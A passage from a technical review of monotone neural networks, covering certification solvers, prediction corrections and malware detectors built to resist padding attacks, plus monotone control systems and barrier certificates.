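This penalty usually left the lowest slope just below zero, probably because squaring makes the penalty for a tiny violation negligible. Liu and colleagues therefore introduced a small constant b. However, their formula squares max(b, −slope), which is constant for slopes above −b, so it does not correct the smallest violations. Squaring max(0, b − slope) would penalise every slope below b and leave a safety margin.

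Random points cover a domain poorly when it has many dimensions. For the blog data, which has 276 inputs, Liu and colleagues added a layer that first compresses those with no required direction into ten numbers.

Sivaraman and colleagues instead use the solver to choose where to correct the network. For each training case, the solver finds the weaker warning and the stronger warning that each violate monotonicity most. When the network predicts a number, they relabel the case and both counterexamples with the average of the three predictions. When it predicts a class, they give the counterexamples the original case's label. They then retrain the network and search again.

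The extra training data also improved accuracy. On a dataset of Boston house prices, the squared error dropped from 14.37 to 11.66 when the predicted price had to fall as crime rose. But counterexamples usually remained, so this method still needs a certificate or a correction at run time.

A third option is to add back the steepest fall, as in the earlier section, which requires no retraining. If the solver proves that the slope is never below −L, adding L·w to the score makes it monotone. In the example, L is 1, and adding w changes the slopes from 2 and −1 to 3 and 0. Without the solver, the bound based on the sizes of the weights would require adding 6w. Even an unfinished search helps, because if it has proved a lower bound of −1.2 on the slope, adding 1.2w is enough. The designer must then choose new thresholds, because the correction raises scores across the domain.

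### Correcting each prediction

Sivaraman and colleagues' upper envelope, introduced in the first section, corrects the output without changing the network:

C(w, x) = the highest c(w′, x) over all w′ ≤ w.

Raising w only adds candidates for the maximum, so C cannot fall. In the example, when x = 0.5, the envelope rises to 1 at w = 0.5 and stays there for larger w. When x = 1, it is zero for every w, so the policy is monotone but does not respond to the warning.

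When there are several warnings, the search must consider lowering them together. Suppose two warnings are each 0 or 1, and the score is 1 when both are 0 and 0 otherwise. If the search can lower only one warning, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) get a corrected score of 1 because each can reach (0, 0). The input (1, 1) can't, so it keeps its score of 0, and adding a second warning still lowers the score. A search that can lower both warnings gives every input a corrected score of 1.

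A lower envelope takes the lowest score at any warning at least as strong as the current one. Sivaraman and colleagues choose whichever envelope fits the training data better. For a caution score, the upper envelope is safer because it never makes the policy less cautious than the original network. However, one mistakenly high score at a weak warning also raises the scores at stronger warnings, which can cause unnecessary alarms.

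The correction had little effect on accuracy. For fuel economy, the original squared error was 9.33, and the envelopes' errors ranged from 9.19 to 9.63 depending on which inputs had to be monotone. Each query took a few seconds, compared with 48 minutes for the search for a pair, because the solver searched only the warnings for one fixed x. But query time grows with network size, and a few seconds is already too slow for a car or a malware scanner.

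A time limit can also break the guarantee. Suppose the system chooses its most cautious action whenever the solver takes too long. If the search times out at a weak warning but succeeds at a strong one, the strong warning may get the less cautious action. When the warning has only a few levels, a simpler method avoids this problem by running the network at the current level and every weaker one, then taking the highest score. The system can first round a continuous warning up to one of, say, ten levels.

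### Verified rules for security classifiers

*Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) makes the search for counterexamples part of training. Its classifiers are sets of if-then rules instead of neural networks. One example detects websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency on visitors' computers. It scores a site by adding up the values of all the rules that apply. One rule contributes −1.99 if the site does not use WebAssembly, a format for fast browser code, and runs at most one background task.

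More background tasks should never lower the score. The solver finds two sites that differ only in that one runs one task and the other runs three, yet the site running three scores lower. The training program then adds an inequality that forbids this order for all pairs of inputs that trigger the same rules, retrains the classifier under it, and searches again. This repeats until the classifier passes or no classifier of that form can satisfy all the accumulated inequalities.

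Chen and colleagues chose some directions based on what an attacker would have to pay. They required a Twitter account's spam score never to rise as its number of followers increases, because accounts with more followers cost more on an underground forum. A spammer then has to buy a more expensive account to get a lower score from that feature.

Their results for detecting spam accounts show what the guarantees cost:

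| Model | Spam accounts caught (%) | False alarms (%) | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 87.0 | 2.3 | no |
| Boosted trees with monotone constraints | 86.7 | 2.7 | yes |
| Neural network with non-negative weights | 78.3 | 2.5 | yes |
| Neural network trained on counterexamples near the data | 83.2 | 2.6 | no |
| Verified rules, monotone | 83.2 | 3.2 | yes |
| Verified rules, all five properties | 81.6 | 2.4 | yes |

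For monotonicity alone, constrained trees are the better choice. They also train much faster. Ordinary boosted trees took about a minute, while the rule sets for this dataset took a median of 29 hours. Chen and colleagues' method, however, can enforce other properties at the same time, such as a limit on how much the score can change when an attacker alters features that are cheap to fake.

The neural network in the fourth row shows the risk of training without a final proof. Its training used counterexamples that an attack algorithm found around the training data, but the same kind of attack still found violations afterwards on all three of Chen and colleagues' datasets.

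### Measuring a violation

When a network fails the check, the minimum slope is one measure of how serious the failure is. If the minimum slope is −L, raising a single warning by d can lower the score by at most L·d. In the example, a full warning can lower the score by at most 1, and it lowers the score by exactly that much at x = 1.

Chen and colleagues use a limit of this kind for features that are cheap to fake. They want any input that their classifier rates at least 98 per cent likely to be malicious to still be classified as malicious after those features change. The classifier converts scores into probabilities with the usual sigmoid function, so 98 per cent corresponds to a score of 3.89, and the classification threshold is zero. They therefore only need to prove that changing those features can never lower the score by more than 3.89. A similar limit could make a small violation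 of monotonicity acceptable if the policy's thresholds are far enough apart.

Another measure is the share of the domain on which the score falls as w increases. If the unit square in the example is divided into 100 equal squares, the solver can certify 45 of them, the score falls throughout another 45, and the boundary crosses the remaining ten. The score therefore falls on 45 to 55 per cent of the domain, and smaller squares would narrow this range towards the true value of one half.

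This share understates how many cases the failure affects. For two thirds of the inputs in the example, some stronger warning gives a lower score, because the score may rise a little and then fall by more than it rose. The share also treats all inputs as equally likely. If most real cases have x close to 1, the failure affects nearly all of them.

### How far certification scales

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that deciding whether a ReLU network is monotone is co-NP-complete, which was already known from research on rules extracted from networks. A counterexample is therefore easy to check once found, but no algorithm can settle every case quickly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

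Wurm's proof converts any logical formula of a certain form into a ReLU network g(x) with outputs between 0 and 1 that is zero everywhere exactly when the formula has no solution. Let the score be ReLU(g(x) − w), with w between 0 and 1. If g is always zero, the score is always zero and therefore monotone. If g(x) is positive for some x, the score there falls to zero as w rises, violating the required monotonicity. Certifying this network is therefore as hard as proving that the formula has no solution.

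*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that checking input-output properties is co-NP-hard even for networks with two layers. Wurm shows that checking monotonicity is probably harder still for networks with sigmoid units. But these are worst-case results, and the small networks that Liu and colleagues trained took seconds to check.

Wurm also shows that monotonicity is as hard to check as a guarantee that outputs stay within given limits, so the same solvers can do both. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe an annual test of such solvers. Two of its 25 benchmarks include monotonicity:

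- NN4Sys contains networks that estimate how many records a database query will return or choose the quality of a video stream. The whole benchmark ranges from 33,000 to 37 million parameters, though some of its networks have no monotonicity requirement.
- Collins-RUL-CNN contains three networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component. They have between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters. The monotonicity requirements cover shifts of 5 to 20 per cent from particular test inputs.

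These networks are much larger than those of Liu and colleagues, but the aircraft requirements are local. Proving that a score does not decrease near one test input is much easier than proving it for every input. A seller who cites the size of a certified network should therefore also state how much of the input domain the proof covers.

The winning program, α,β-CROWN, combines case splitting with quickly calculated upper and lower limits on each unit. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the next competition for July 2026 in Lisbon, and the results of that competition are also worth checking when choosing a solver.

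### Training networks that are easy to bound

Much of a solver's work goes into finding limits on what a network can output. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, make this nearly free by building the network as a difference,

c = P − N,

where P and N are networks that rise with every input. Over any box of inputs, c is lowest at worst when P takes its value at the bottom corner and N takes its value at the top corner. Swapping the corners gives an upper limit. Two runs of the network therefore provide both limits.

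The limits can be loose because the method combines values of P and N from opposite corners, which cannot occur at the same time. In the example, P is 2 ReLU(w) and N is 3 ReLU(w + x − 1). The method gives a range from −3 to 2, but the true range is −1 to 2. The same function can have many such decompositions, and some give much tighter limits than others, so Fingerhut and colleagues add the width of the range to the training objective.

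For eight-layer networks on a test function with one input, the resulting range was on average 5 per cent wider than the true one. CROWN, an established method, gave ranges 26 per cent too wide and took 256 times as long. Its refined version, α-CROWN, was almost exact but took 20,600 times as long. The new networks predicted nearly as well as unrestricted ones, although Fingerhut and colleagues tested only problems with numerical outputs.

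Fast limits on the output restrict how far the score can fall as the warning w grows, but they do not make the policy monotone in w, because N may also rise with w. For a fixed x, P cannot fall as w grows, so the score can fall by no more than the increase in N. A system can calculate that limit for each case by running N twice. If the designer disconnects the warning from N, the score is monotone in w by construction and can still respond to x in either direction.

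### How a certificate can mislead

A certificate can be correct for a domain that is too narrow to be useful. If w and x in the example run only from 0 to 0.5, the second unit is always off and the slope is always 2, so the solver will certify the original, faulty network on this smaller square. The limits on x matter as much as those on w, because the failure at x = 1 is outside the square even when the warning is weak. Clipping both w and x at 0.5 would extend the guarantee to the whole unit square, but the policy could then no longer distinguish between values above 0.5 for either input.

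If the domain is too wide, the solver's only counterexample may be an impossible input. A box, for example, may include a person with more juvenile convictions than total convictions. The designer can exclude such inputs by adding linear inequalities, but must then make sure that the deployed system rejects them as well.

Rounding can also reverse two scores that would be in the right order under exact arithmetic. Suppose a network computes 3h − 2h, where h rises with the warning, and the computer keeps two significant digits. At h = 0.33 it gets 0.99 − 0.66 = 0.33. At h = 0.34 it rounds 1.02 to 1.0 and gets 1.0 − 0.68 = 0.32, so the score falls. Real computers usually keep at least seven digits, so such falls are tiny, but they can still cross a threshold.

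Rounding errors can make a stronger warning produce a lower computed score. This does not happen in networks with non-negative weights if the computer always adds the terms in the same order, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. For other networks, the designer can require the score to rise with the warning at a minimum slope m above zero, and let the warning change only in steps of size d. If m·d is more than twice the largest rounding error in a score, a stronger warning always gives a higher computed score. Solvers make rounding errors too, which is another reason to require a margin above zero.

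The deployed network may also differ from the one the solver checked. For example, one database system in the NN4Sys benchmark originally switched between small networks arranged in a tree. The competition's solvers could not handle this conveniently, so the benchmark's creators trained one larger network instead. A proof about the larger network does not apply to the tree. Retraining a network, storing its weights with fewer digits or changing the preprocessing can also void a certificate, so the certificate should identify the exact network file and preprocessing code it covers.

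Hardware faults can change a network's weights after deployment. Wurm shows that proving a property for every network whose weights lie within small ranges can be far harder than proving it for one fixed network. This is true even for networks without ReLU units, which are easy to check when their weights are fixed. A practical alternative is to regularly compare a checksum of the stored weights with that of the certified ones.

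Finally, the verification program may be wrong. The 2025 competition deducted 150 points for an incorrect answer and gave 10 for a correct one. It also included a benchmark called SoundnessBench, in which every network has a hidden counterexample, so any program that reports a proof there probably has a bug. For some counterexamples, the outputs that programs reported differed from those the standard software computed. One entrant, SobolBox, could report that a property held after only sampling and local optimisation, which Kaulen and colleagues describe as "high-confidence but unsound". A buyer should therefore ask for a proof that an independent program can check.

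## How monotone detectors fare against attackers: malware detection

Malware detection tests directional guarantees against attackers who profit from breaking them. A detector extracts features from a file, such as the library functions it imports, and computes a malware score from them. Here the features are the warnings, the malware score is the caution score, and blocking the file is the cautious action. The guarantee is that adding features to a file never lowers its score.

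### Padding a file with harmless content

An ordinary detector also learns which features are typical of harmless files and lowers the score when it finds them. An attacker can therefore leave the malicious code unchanged and add harmless-looking content until the score drops below the threshold. Spammers can do the same by adding words common in ordinary email.

An attacker can evade a detector by adding very little. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) gave the attacker full knowledge of each model. Seven added words got every spam message past a filter trained on emails from 2006, and four were enough for a filter trained on a 2007 collection. A malware detector that looked for six-byte sequences missed every malicious file once the attacker had added 41 harmless sequences.

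Suppose a detector adds 3 points for recording keystrokes and 2 for starting whenever the computer does, subtracts 1 for each common printing function, and blocks files that score 4 or more. A program with both suspicious features scores 5. If the attacker imports two printing functions that the program never uses, the score falls to 3 and the detector allows it. If no feature can have a negative weight, the printing functions add nothing to the score and it stays at 5. To evade the detector, the attacker then has to remove a suspicious feature, which may stop the malware from working.

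The drawback is that the detector ignores all evidence that a file is harmless. An accessibility tool might record keystrokes and start with the computer for good reasons, but nothing else in the file can lower its score. More generally, a harmless file that has every feature of a malicious one must score at least as high.

### Which features can serve as warnings

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, sorted features by how easily an attacker could change them in each direction. They started with about 200,000 features from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs and runs them in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. An imported function makes a good warning because an attacker can easily import functions the malware never uses, but can't easily remove one it needs. The internet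 addresses a program contacts are not good warnings, because the attacker can replace them at will. The sorting left about 100,000 features.

Some features became usable only after Incer and colleagues redefined them. An attacker can strip a trusted company's signature from a file but should find it hard to obtain one, so the warning is a missing signature. Attackers can also use packers, which compress or encrypt a program to hide its contents. If each packer had its own feature, switching packers would turn one warning off and another on, so a single feature covers all packers and stays on when the attacker switches.

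Incer and colleagues then trained boosted decision trees that were monotone in all the remaining features. The full dataset contained over a million programs. For each of five dates in 2013 and 2014, they trained on 500,000 earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000. On average, the monotone trees caught 61.9 per cent of malware and flagged 1.0 per cent of harmless files. Ordinary trees caught 74.6 per cent of malware and flagged 0.9 per cent of harmless files.

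Incer and colleagues describe this in their abstract as a drop of about 13 per cent, but it is a drop of 12.7 percentage points. In relative terms, the monotone trees caught 17 per cent less malware than the ordinary trees. Part of this loss comes from features that they removed for the monotone trees but kept for the ordinary ones. They did not test ordinary trees without those features, so their results don't show how much of the loss comes from monotonicity.

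The gap narrowed as the models aged. When Incer and colleagues tested the March 2013 models on files from June 2014, the ordinary trees caught 46.6 per cent of malware and the monotone trees 44.3 per cent. Both also flagged about four times as many harmless files as before. A monotone detector needs retraining just as an ordinary one does.

### Running both kinds of detector

A system can recover most of the loss by blocking a file if an ordinary or a monotone detector flags it. The combination is not monotone, but padding cannot unblock a file that the monotone detector flags. Incer and colleagues built one that caught 73 per cent of malware at a false-positive rate of about 1 per cent. The monotone part alone caught 56 per cent, and an attacker who can only add features cannot hide any of those files. The other 17 per cent are caught only if the attacker does not pad them.

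The two detectors share a limit on false alarms, and how the designer divides it between them affects how well the combination withstands attack. One version, with a total false-positive rate of 0.98 per cent, caught 72.2 per cent of malware when there was no attack, but the monotone part guaranteed only 37.2 points of that under attack. Another, with a total rate of 1.00 per cent, caught almost as much without an attack, 71.9 per cent, and guaranteed far more under attack, 51.4 points.

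Microsoft quickly adopted the idea, deploying its first monotone models, logistic regressions, in the cloud service behind its Defender antivirus in late 2018. In 2019, it reported running three monotone classifiers alongside its ordinary ones. The monotone classifiers caught less malware overall than the ordinary ones, but one "uniquely" blocked malware on an average of 200,000 devices a month. That figure suggests that attackers do add harmless features, although Microsoft gave no false-alarm rate.

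One of its examples is LockerGoga, ransomware that appeared in early 2019 with a valid digital signature. Some malware authors obtain such signatures by impersonating real businesses. Microsoft's monotone models ignore signatures, so a valid one doesn't help the attacker. Incer and colleagues' design is more vulnerable to this tactic, because a signature from a trusted company turns off a warning. They limited the risk by trusting only well-known companies that had signed at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in the training data.

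Microsoft used another learned model to combine its classifiers' scores, and that model may not preserve the guarantee. Padding a file can lower the ordinary classifiers' scores while the monotone scores stay the same, so the combined score can fall. To prevent this, a high enough monotone score must block the file by itself.

### Non-negative weights on raw bytes

Fleshman and colleagues also tested MalConv, a neural network that processes a file's raw bytes instead of features chosen by experts. They appended an unused section to each of 1,000 malicious files and filled it with bytes chosen to lower the score. This got 95.4 per cent of the files past the ordinary network, but only 0.6 per cent past a version with non-negative weights. Without an attack, the constraint lowered accuracy from 94.1 to 89.4 per cent, mostly because the network missed more malware. The spam filters' accuracy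 fell further, from 96.5 to 82.6 per cent on the 2006 emails and from 99.7 to 93.6 per cent on the 2007 ones.

A working guarantee would have allowed no evasions, so Fleshman and colleagues investigated the 0.6 per cent that succeeded. MalConv pads every file to 2.1 million bytes with an end-of-file marker. Malicious files in the training data were shorter on average, so the network had learned to count the marker as weak evidence of malware. Appending a section, even one of random bytes, replaced some of the markers and so removed some of that evidence. Fleshman and colleagues suggest fixing the marker's contribution at zero.

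Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili (2021), in *Mal2GCN*, found a much larger failure. They inserted harmless-looking code into a malicious program's source code and compiled 2,000 variants. The non-negative MalConv missed 99.92 per cent of them, compared with 92.85 per cent for the ordinary version. They also cite earlier attacks that evaded the non-negative network by appending bytes, including one by Ebrahimi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Binary Black-box Evasion Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Static Malware Detectors*.

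Kargarnovin and colleagues trace the weakness to MalConv's first step, which looks up a list of learned numbers for each byte. A byte's value is only a label, so a byte of 200 is not a stronger warning than a byte of 100, and non-negative weights in later layers cannot create an order that the input lacks. They also suspect that recompiling the program destroyed many of the byte sequences that the network treated as malicious, even though the attacker had only added source code.

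Their own detector counts the library calls and text strings in each of a program's functions and combines them using a graph of which functions call which. With non-negative weights throughout, it caught all 2,000 variants, and its ordinary accuracy fell only from 97.4 to 96.4 per cent. With only the final classifier constrained, it caught 8.6 per cent of the variants, compared with 40.1 per cent for the unconstrained version.

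The perfect score is limited evidence because all the variants came from one program. The guarantee also has a gap, because the detector averages over a program's functions. Adding code to an existing function can only raise that function's counts, but adding a new function can lower the average. For example, if two functions have values of 4 and 0, their average is 2, and adding two more functions with values of 0 lowers it to 1. The attack put its code inside existing functions, so it did not test the effect of adding new ones.

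### Taking the maximum instead

A maximum does not have this problem, because adding items to a list can never lower its largest value. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, use this fact to detect malicious Android apps. Each feature is a piece of text, such as the name of a permission to send text messages. A neural network φ turns each feature s into 200 numbers. For an app with the set of features S, the score is

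c(S) = b + Σⱼ aⱼ maxₛ φⱼ(s), with every aⱼ ≥ 0,

where the maximum is over all s in S. Adding a feature can only raise the maxima, so it can never lower the score. The network φ needs no constraint because it processes each feature separately. It can also process text that never appeared in training, which matters because 85 per cent of the distinct features in the test period were new.

Herzog and colleagues trained detectors on apps from 2021, updated them every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested them on 30 months of apps up to December 2024. Their simulated attackers added up to 100 fragments of code from harmless apps to each malicious one. The strongest attacker knew the model and always chose the fragment that best helped the malware evade detection. For all but one of the existing non-monotone detectors, it disguised at least 95.7 per cent of the malware that each had caught.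 For the remaining one, it disguised 64.4 per cent. It never succeeded against a fully monotone detector.

The table shows how much monotonicity reduced detection performance when nobody attacked. The F1 score combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 100.

| Detector | F1, ordinary | F1, monotone | Loss in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
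| Linear model | 30.5 | 23.6 | 6.9 | 23% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 14.2 | 37% |
| Standard neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 24.4 | 65% |
| Maximum, 10,000 chosen features | 42.9 | 35.0 | 7.9 | 18% |
| Maximum, all features | 48.1 | 38.4 | 9.7 | 20% |

Using all the features helps because it makes harmless and malicious apps easier to tell apart. Herzog and colleagues found that with 10,000 chosen features, 32 per cent of malware had no feature that would force a monotone detector to score it above a harmless app. With all features, the share fell to 3 per cent. Constraining only the output layer of the standard network failed, as in Kargarnovin and colleagues' tests. The strongest attacker still evaded the network every time, and the network's F1 score fell to 17.5.

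An ordinary detector can partly recover by training on apps that attackers have modified. When Herzog and colleagues included these apps in the monthly updates, the ordinary version of their best detector scored 36.7. It scored 30.3 when the attacker kept modifying each app until the detector was also too confident to send it to a human analyst. The monotone version scored 38.4 in both cases, so it was 1.7 or 8.1 points ahead when attackers modified every malicious app, but it was 9.7 points behind when they modified none. Which detector is better on its own depends on how much of the malware attackers have modified.

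### Scores that rise while a program runs

*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2018) uses a monotone detector to score a program from a log of its actions. The log grows as the program runs, and the detector stops the program once the score crosses a threshold. New lines can add patterns of behaviour but never remove one, and the detector combines the patterns by taking maxima. The score therefore never falls, even if the program follows a suspicious action with many harmless ones.

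Chistyakov and colleagues trained the detectors on 2.9 million logs and measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious program scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. On complete logs, an ordinary network reached 0.999998 and the best monotone one 0.9938. This small difference means that the monotone network ranked about 3,000 times as many pairs in the wrong order.

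The result reversed in real-time detection. A detector that can stop a program at any moment in effect uses the highest score so far. This lowered the ordinary network's AUC to 0.511 in a sample of 1,000 logs, barely better than chance. The network had relied on harmless actions to lower its scores, and those actions might come only after it had raised an alarm. The monotone network's AUC was unchanged because its latest score is always its highest so far.

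The highest score so far is an upper envelope, like the correction that Sivaraman and colleagues applied to trained networks with little loss of accuracy. Here it made the ordinary network useless, so a designer who plans to add an envelope after training should measure accuracy with the envelope in place.

A monotone detector can still detect malware late. In one example, a ransomware program's score rose steadily as it encrypted files, but crossed the threshold only after about 350 logged events. Stopping the program then would have saved the files it had not yet encrypted.

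### Replacing one feature with another

An attacker can evade a monotone detector by substitution, without reducing the total amount of suspicious activity. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) gives the example of replacing calls to CreateFile with calls to an equivalent function, CreateFileEx. One count falls and the other rises, so monotonicity in the separate counts doesn't guarantee that the detector's score won't fall. Monotonicity in their sum would guarantee it.

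Their method, ERDALT, is designed to learn such combinations. A linear layer L transforms the features, and a monotone network computes the score from the result. For each known attack, the designer records the change δ that it makes to the features. In the example, δ is −1 for CreateFile and +1 for CreateFileEx. Training penalises the linear layer if any entry of L(δ) is negative. Adding the two counts avoids the penalty, because −1 + 1 = 0.

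If L(δ) ≥ 0 for every available change, combining changes does not help the attacker. Because L is linear,

L(x + δ₁ + … + δₙ) − L(x) = L(δ₁) + … + L(δₙ) ≥ 0,

where x stands for all the original features. The inputs to the monotone network cannot fall, so neither can the score. The proof assumes that the designer knows every possible δ. In practice, ERDALT learns from a sample of attacks and uses a penalty, so Gimenez and colleagues call it empirically robust rather than certified.

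They trained it with 1,033 attacked files and then ran eight attacks on 200 malicious files that each detector had caught. Robustness is the share of these files that the detector still caught under all eight attacks.

| Network | AUC (%) | Robustness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6 | 82.0 |
| Monotone only | 87.4 | 71.5 |
| Linear layer only | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| ERDALT, with both | 93.0 | 96.0 |

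The monotone network without the linear layer was less robust than the ordinary one. Its inputs came from EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features that includes each byte value's share of a file. Adding text to a file lowers the shares of other bytes. Those decreases alone cannot raise a monotone network's score, so constraining the wrong features can help the attacker.

Gimenez and colleagues also prove that every robust detector is equivalent to some transformation of the features followed by a monotone function. The robust detector's own decision can serve as the new feature, since no permitted attack can change it from malicious to harmless. Requiring monotonicity therefore does not rule out any robust detector if the designer has the right features, but the theorem does not help to find them.

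### Attacks outside the guarantee

Removing a suspicious feature is the most direct way to evade a monotone detector. Incer and colleagues expect this to be difficult, but *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) points out that deletions are often easy and trains its detectors to resist both insertions and deletions. Chen and colleagues' verified security classifiers likewise combine monotonicity with limits on the effect of changes that are easy to make.

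An attacker can also hide features without changing what the program does. Kargarnovin and colleagues note that malware can encrypt its text and decrypt it only when it runs, or load libraries at runtime so that they do not appear in the file's import list. Packing hides much of the file at once. A warning for packed files helps, but packing raises that warning while removing the warnings from the hidden contents, and monotonicity does not determine which effect is larger. Running the file in a sandbox can reveal what it hides, although Gimenez and colleagues warn that malware can check for a sandbox and behave harmlessly there.

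The feature extractor can fail too. If it processes only the first 2.1 million bytes of a file, an attacker may be able to move malicious code beyond that point by inserting harmless content before it. If an update to the extractor stops it from recognising a library, the warning disappears even if the file has not changed. The guarantee requires that no change the attacker can make lowers any extracted warning.

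Finally, Herzog and colleagues warn that an attacker could poison a monotone detector's training data by adding malicious features to harmless apps. If training then gives those features little weight, the detector will miss real malware that has them, even though it is still monotone.

### Choosing warnings and measuring the price

For warnings, a designer should choose features that an attacker can add but not remove. To check a candidate, the designer can apply known attacks to a sample of malware and compare the feature's value before and after. If an attack lowers the value, the designer must drop the feature or combine it with others. Features that the attacker cannot change at all can stay among the other inputs x, where they may lower the score as well as raise it, so the detector can still use some evidence that a file is harmless.

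Gimenez and colleagues tried this selection with boosted trees, and their results separate the two losses in performance that Incer and colleagues measured together. Ordinary trees had an AUC of 97.5 per cent with all the EMBER features. Keeping only the features that no recorded attack had lowered reduced the AUC by 3.7 points, to 93.8 per cent, and making the trees monotone reduced it by another 7.1 points, to 86.7 per cent.

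None of the eight attacks succeeded against either kind of tree on the selected features. An ordinary random forest also resisted every attack and had a higher AUC, 95.2 per cent, beating ERDALT on both measures. But the ordinary models have no proof of robustness to other ways of adding features. The monotone models give up a further 7.1 points for that protection, which these tests could not measure.

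The performance lost to the monotone constraint varies so much that designers have to measure it on their own data. Constrained trees lost almost nothing in Chen and colleagues' tests on Twitter spam, while the standard network for Android malware lost nearly two thirds of its F1 score. For a fair comparison, a designer would train an ordinary model on all features, an ordinary model on the selected features and a monotone model on the selected features. The designer would then test all three on files newer than the training data, with thresholds set to give the same false-positive rate.

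## From one decision to a sequence of decisions

A malware detector classifies each file separately. The controller of a car or power station makes many decisions in a row, and each one changes the situation for the next, so more caution at every step can lead to more harm overall.

Suppose a car is 100 metres from a railway crossing, and a train will block the crossing from 8 to 14 seconds from now. The policy controls only the car's speed and has no information about trains. Without a warning, the car drives at 20 metres per second and crosses after 5 seconds. A warning of ice slows it to 10 metres per second, so it arrives after 10 seconds and hits the train. A stronger warning slows it to 5 metres per second, so it arrives after 20 seconds, when the train has gone. The policy is monotone because the car's speed falls as the warning gets stronger, but the harm rises and then falls.

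No proof about the policy alone could rule out this accident, because it also depends on the train. A guarantee about outcomes also needs an assumption about how the world responds. Even the guarantee about actions is limited, because it only compares inputs with the same x. After one second, the fast car and the slow car are in different places, so x differs and the guarantee no longer covers their next actions.

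### Worlds that preserve the order

Describe the state of the world by a list of numbers s, where higher means worse, and let u be an input that pushes the state up, such as the traffic entering a motorway. The next state is f(s, u). This is a monotone dynamical system if

s ≤ s′ and u ≤ u′ imply f(s, u) ≤ f(s′, u′).

A set of unsafe states is upper-closed if raising any of the numbers in an unsafe state always gives another unsafe state. For example, the set of states with more than 40 vehicles in some segment of the motorway is upper-closed.

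Suppose one run starts at or below another, and its input is at or below the other's at every step. If the first run's state is at or below the second's at time t, then by the definition it is also at or below the second's at time t + 1, so by induction this order holds at every step. Because the unsafe set is upper-closed, the second run is unsafe whenever the first is. Reducing the input at every step therefore cannot turn a safe run into an unsafe one.

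The car's motion passes this test because a car that drives more slowly stays further back. The unsafe set fails it because the set is not upper-closed in either direction. While the train is there, a car on the crossing is in danger, but a car before or past the crossing is not.

### Policies that react too sharply

The proof assumes that the input is lower at every step, and a policy that responds to the state can break this assumption. Suppose a tank loses 1 unit of water per step and overflows above 9.5 units. The policy lets in 6 units when the level is below 5 and none otherwise. A tank that starts at 5 goes to 4, then 9, then back down to 5, and repeats without overflowing. A tank that starts at 4.9 goes straight to 9.9 and overflows. If the level were 4.9 instead of 5 because a warning had made the policy let in 0.1 units less one step earlier, the warning would have caused the overflow.

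The policy in this example is monotone, because it never lets in more water at a higher level, but it reacts too sharply. The next level is s − 1 + u(s), which preserves the order of levels only if the intake falls by no more than 1 unit for each extra unit in the tank. In general, the designer has to check the policy and the world together. The next state must never fall as the current state rises, and it must never rise as the warning rises. If both conditions hold and the warnings come from outside the system, stronger warnings can never lead to a worse state at any later time.

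### Barrier certificates

Knowing that worse states stay worse does not establish that the system avoids the unsafe set. The usual proof of that is a barrier certificate, a function B of the state with a level δ such that

- B(s) ≤ δ for every possible starting state,
- B(s) > δ for every unsafe state, and
- if B(s) ≤ δ, then B(f(s, u)) ≤ δ for every allowed input u.

Every run starts at or below δ and no step can take it above, so it never becomes unsafe.

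In a monotone system, a single state z can sometimes certify that every run is safe. The state z must be safe and at least as high as every starting state, and one step from z with the highest input must lead to a state at or below z, so that f(z, u_max) ≤ z. Every run then stays at or below z, and because the unsafe set is upper-closed, every state at or below z is safe.

Such a z does not always exist. Suppose two tanks start with 3 and 0 units and swap their contents at every step, and a total of 5 or more is unsafe. The total is always 3, so the system is safe. But z would have to be at least (3, 0), and swapping its entries must not raise either one, so the entries would have to be equal and at least 3. Their total would be at least 6, which is unsafe. The function B(s) = s₁ + s₂ with δ = 3 works instead and is also monotone.

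### When a monotone certificate exists

In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour prove that a monotone system with an upper-closed unsafe set is safe for every allowed input exactly when it has a monotone barrier certificate.

The induction above proves one direction. For the other, suppose the system is safe, and let C be the set of all states at or below a reachable state. Let B be 0 on C and 1 elsewhere. B is monotone because any state below a member of C is also in C. C contains no unsafe state, since a reachable state at or above it would then be unsafe too. No step leaves C, because if s is at or below a reachable state r, then f(s, u) is at or below f(r, u), which is also reachable.

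They prove a similar result for choosing controls. When the control has a lowest setting, however, safety alone is a simple problem, because always using that setting keeps every state at or below where any other control would put it. If any control is safe, this one is. A controller that lets no cars onto a motorway is safe in this sense, but a useful controller has to do more than keep the system safe.

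### Learning the certificate

The theorem does not supply a usable B when the system's equations are unknown. Alavi and colleagues assume a simulator that returns the next state for any state and input, and divide the states into boxes. Because f and B are both monotone, checking two corners of each box is enough. The check requires that if B is at most δ at the lowest corner, it is also at most δ one step after the highest corner. This covers every state in the box, but it can reject a valid certificate if the boxes are too large.

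A certificate that uses several steps can work with larger boxes. A K-step certificate requires only that after K consecutive states with B ≤ δ, the next state also has B ≤ δ. For a motorway with two segments, a one-step certificate took 103,000 boxes, while a 100-step certificate took four.

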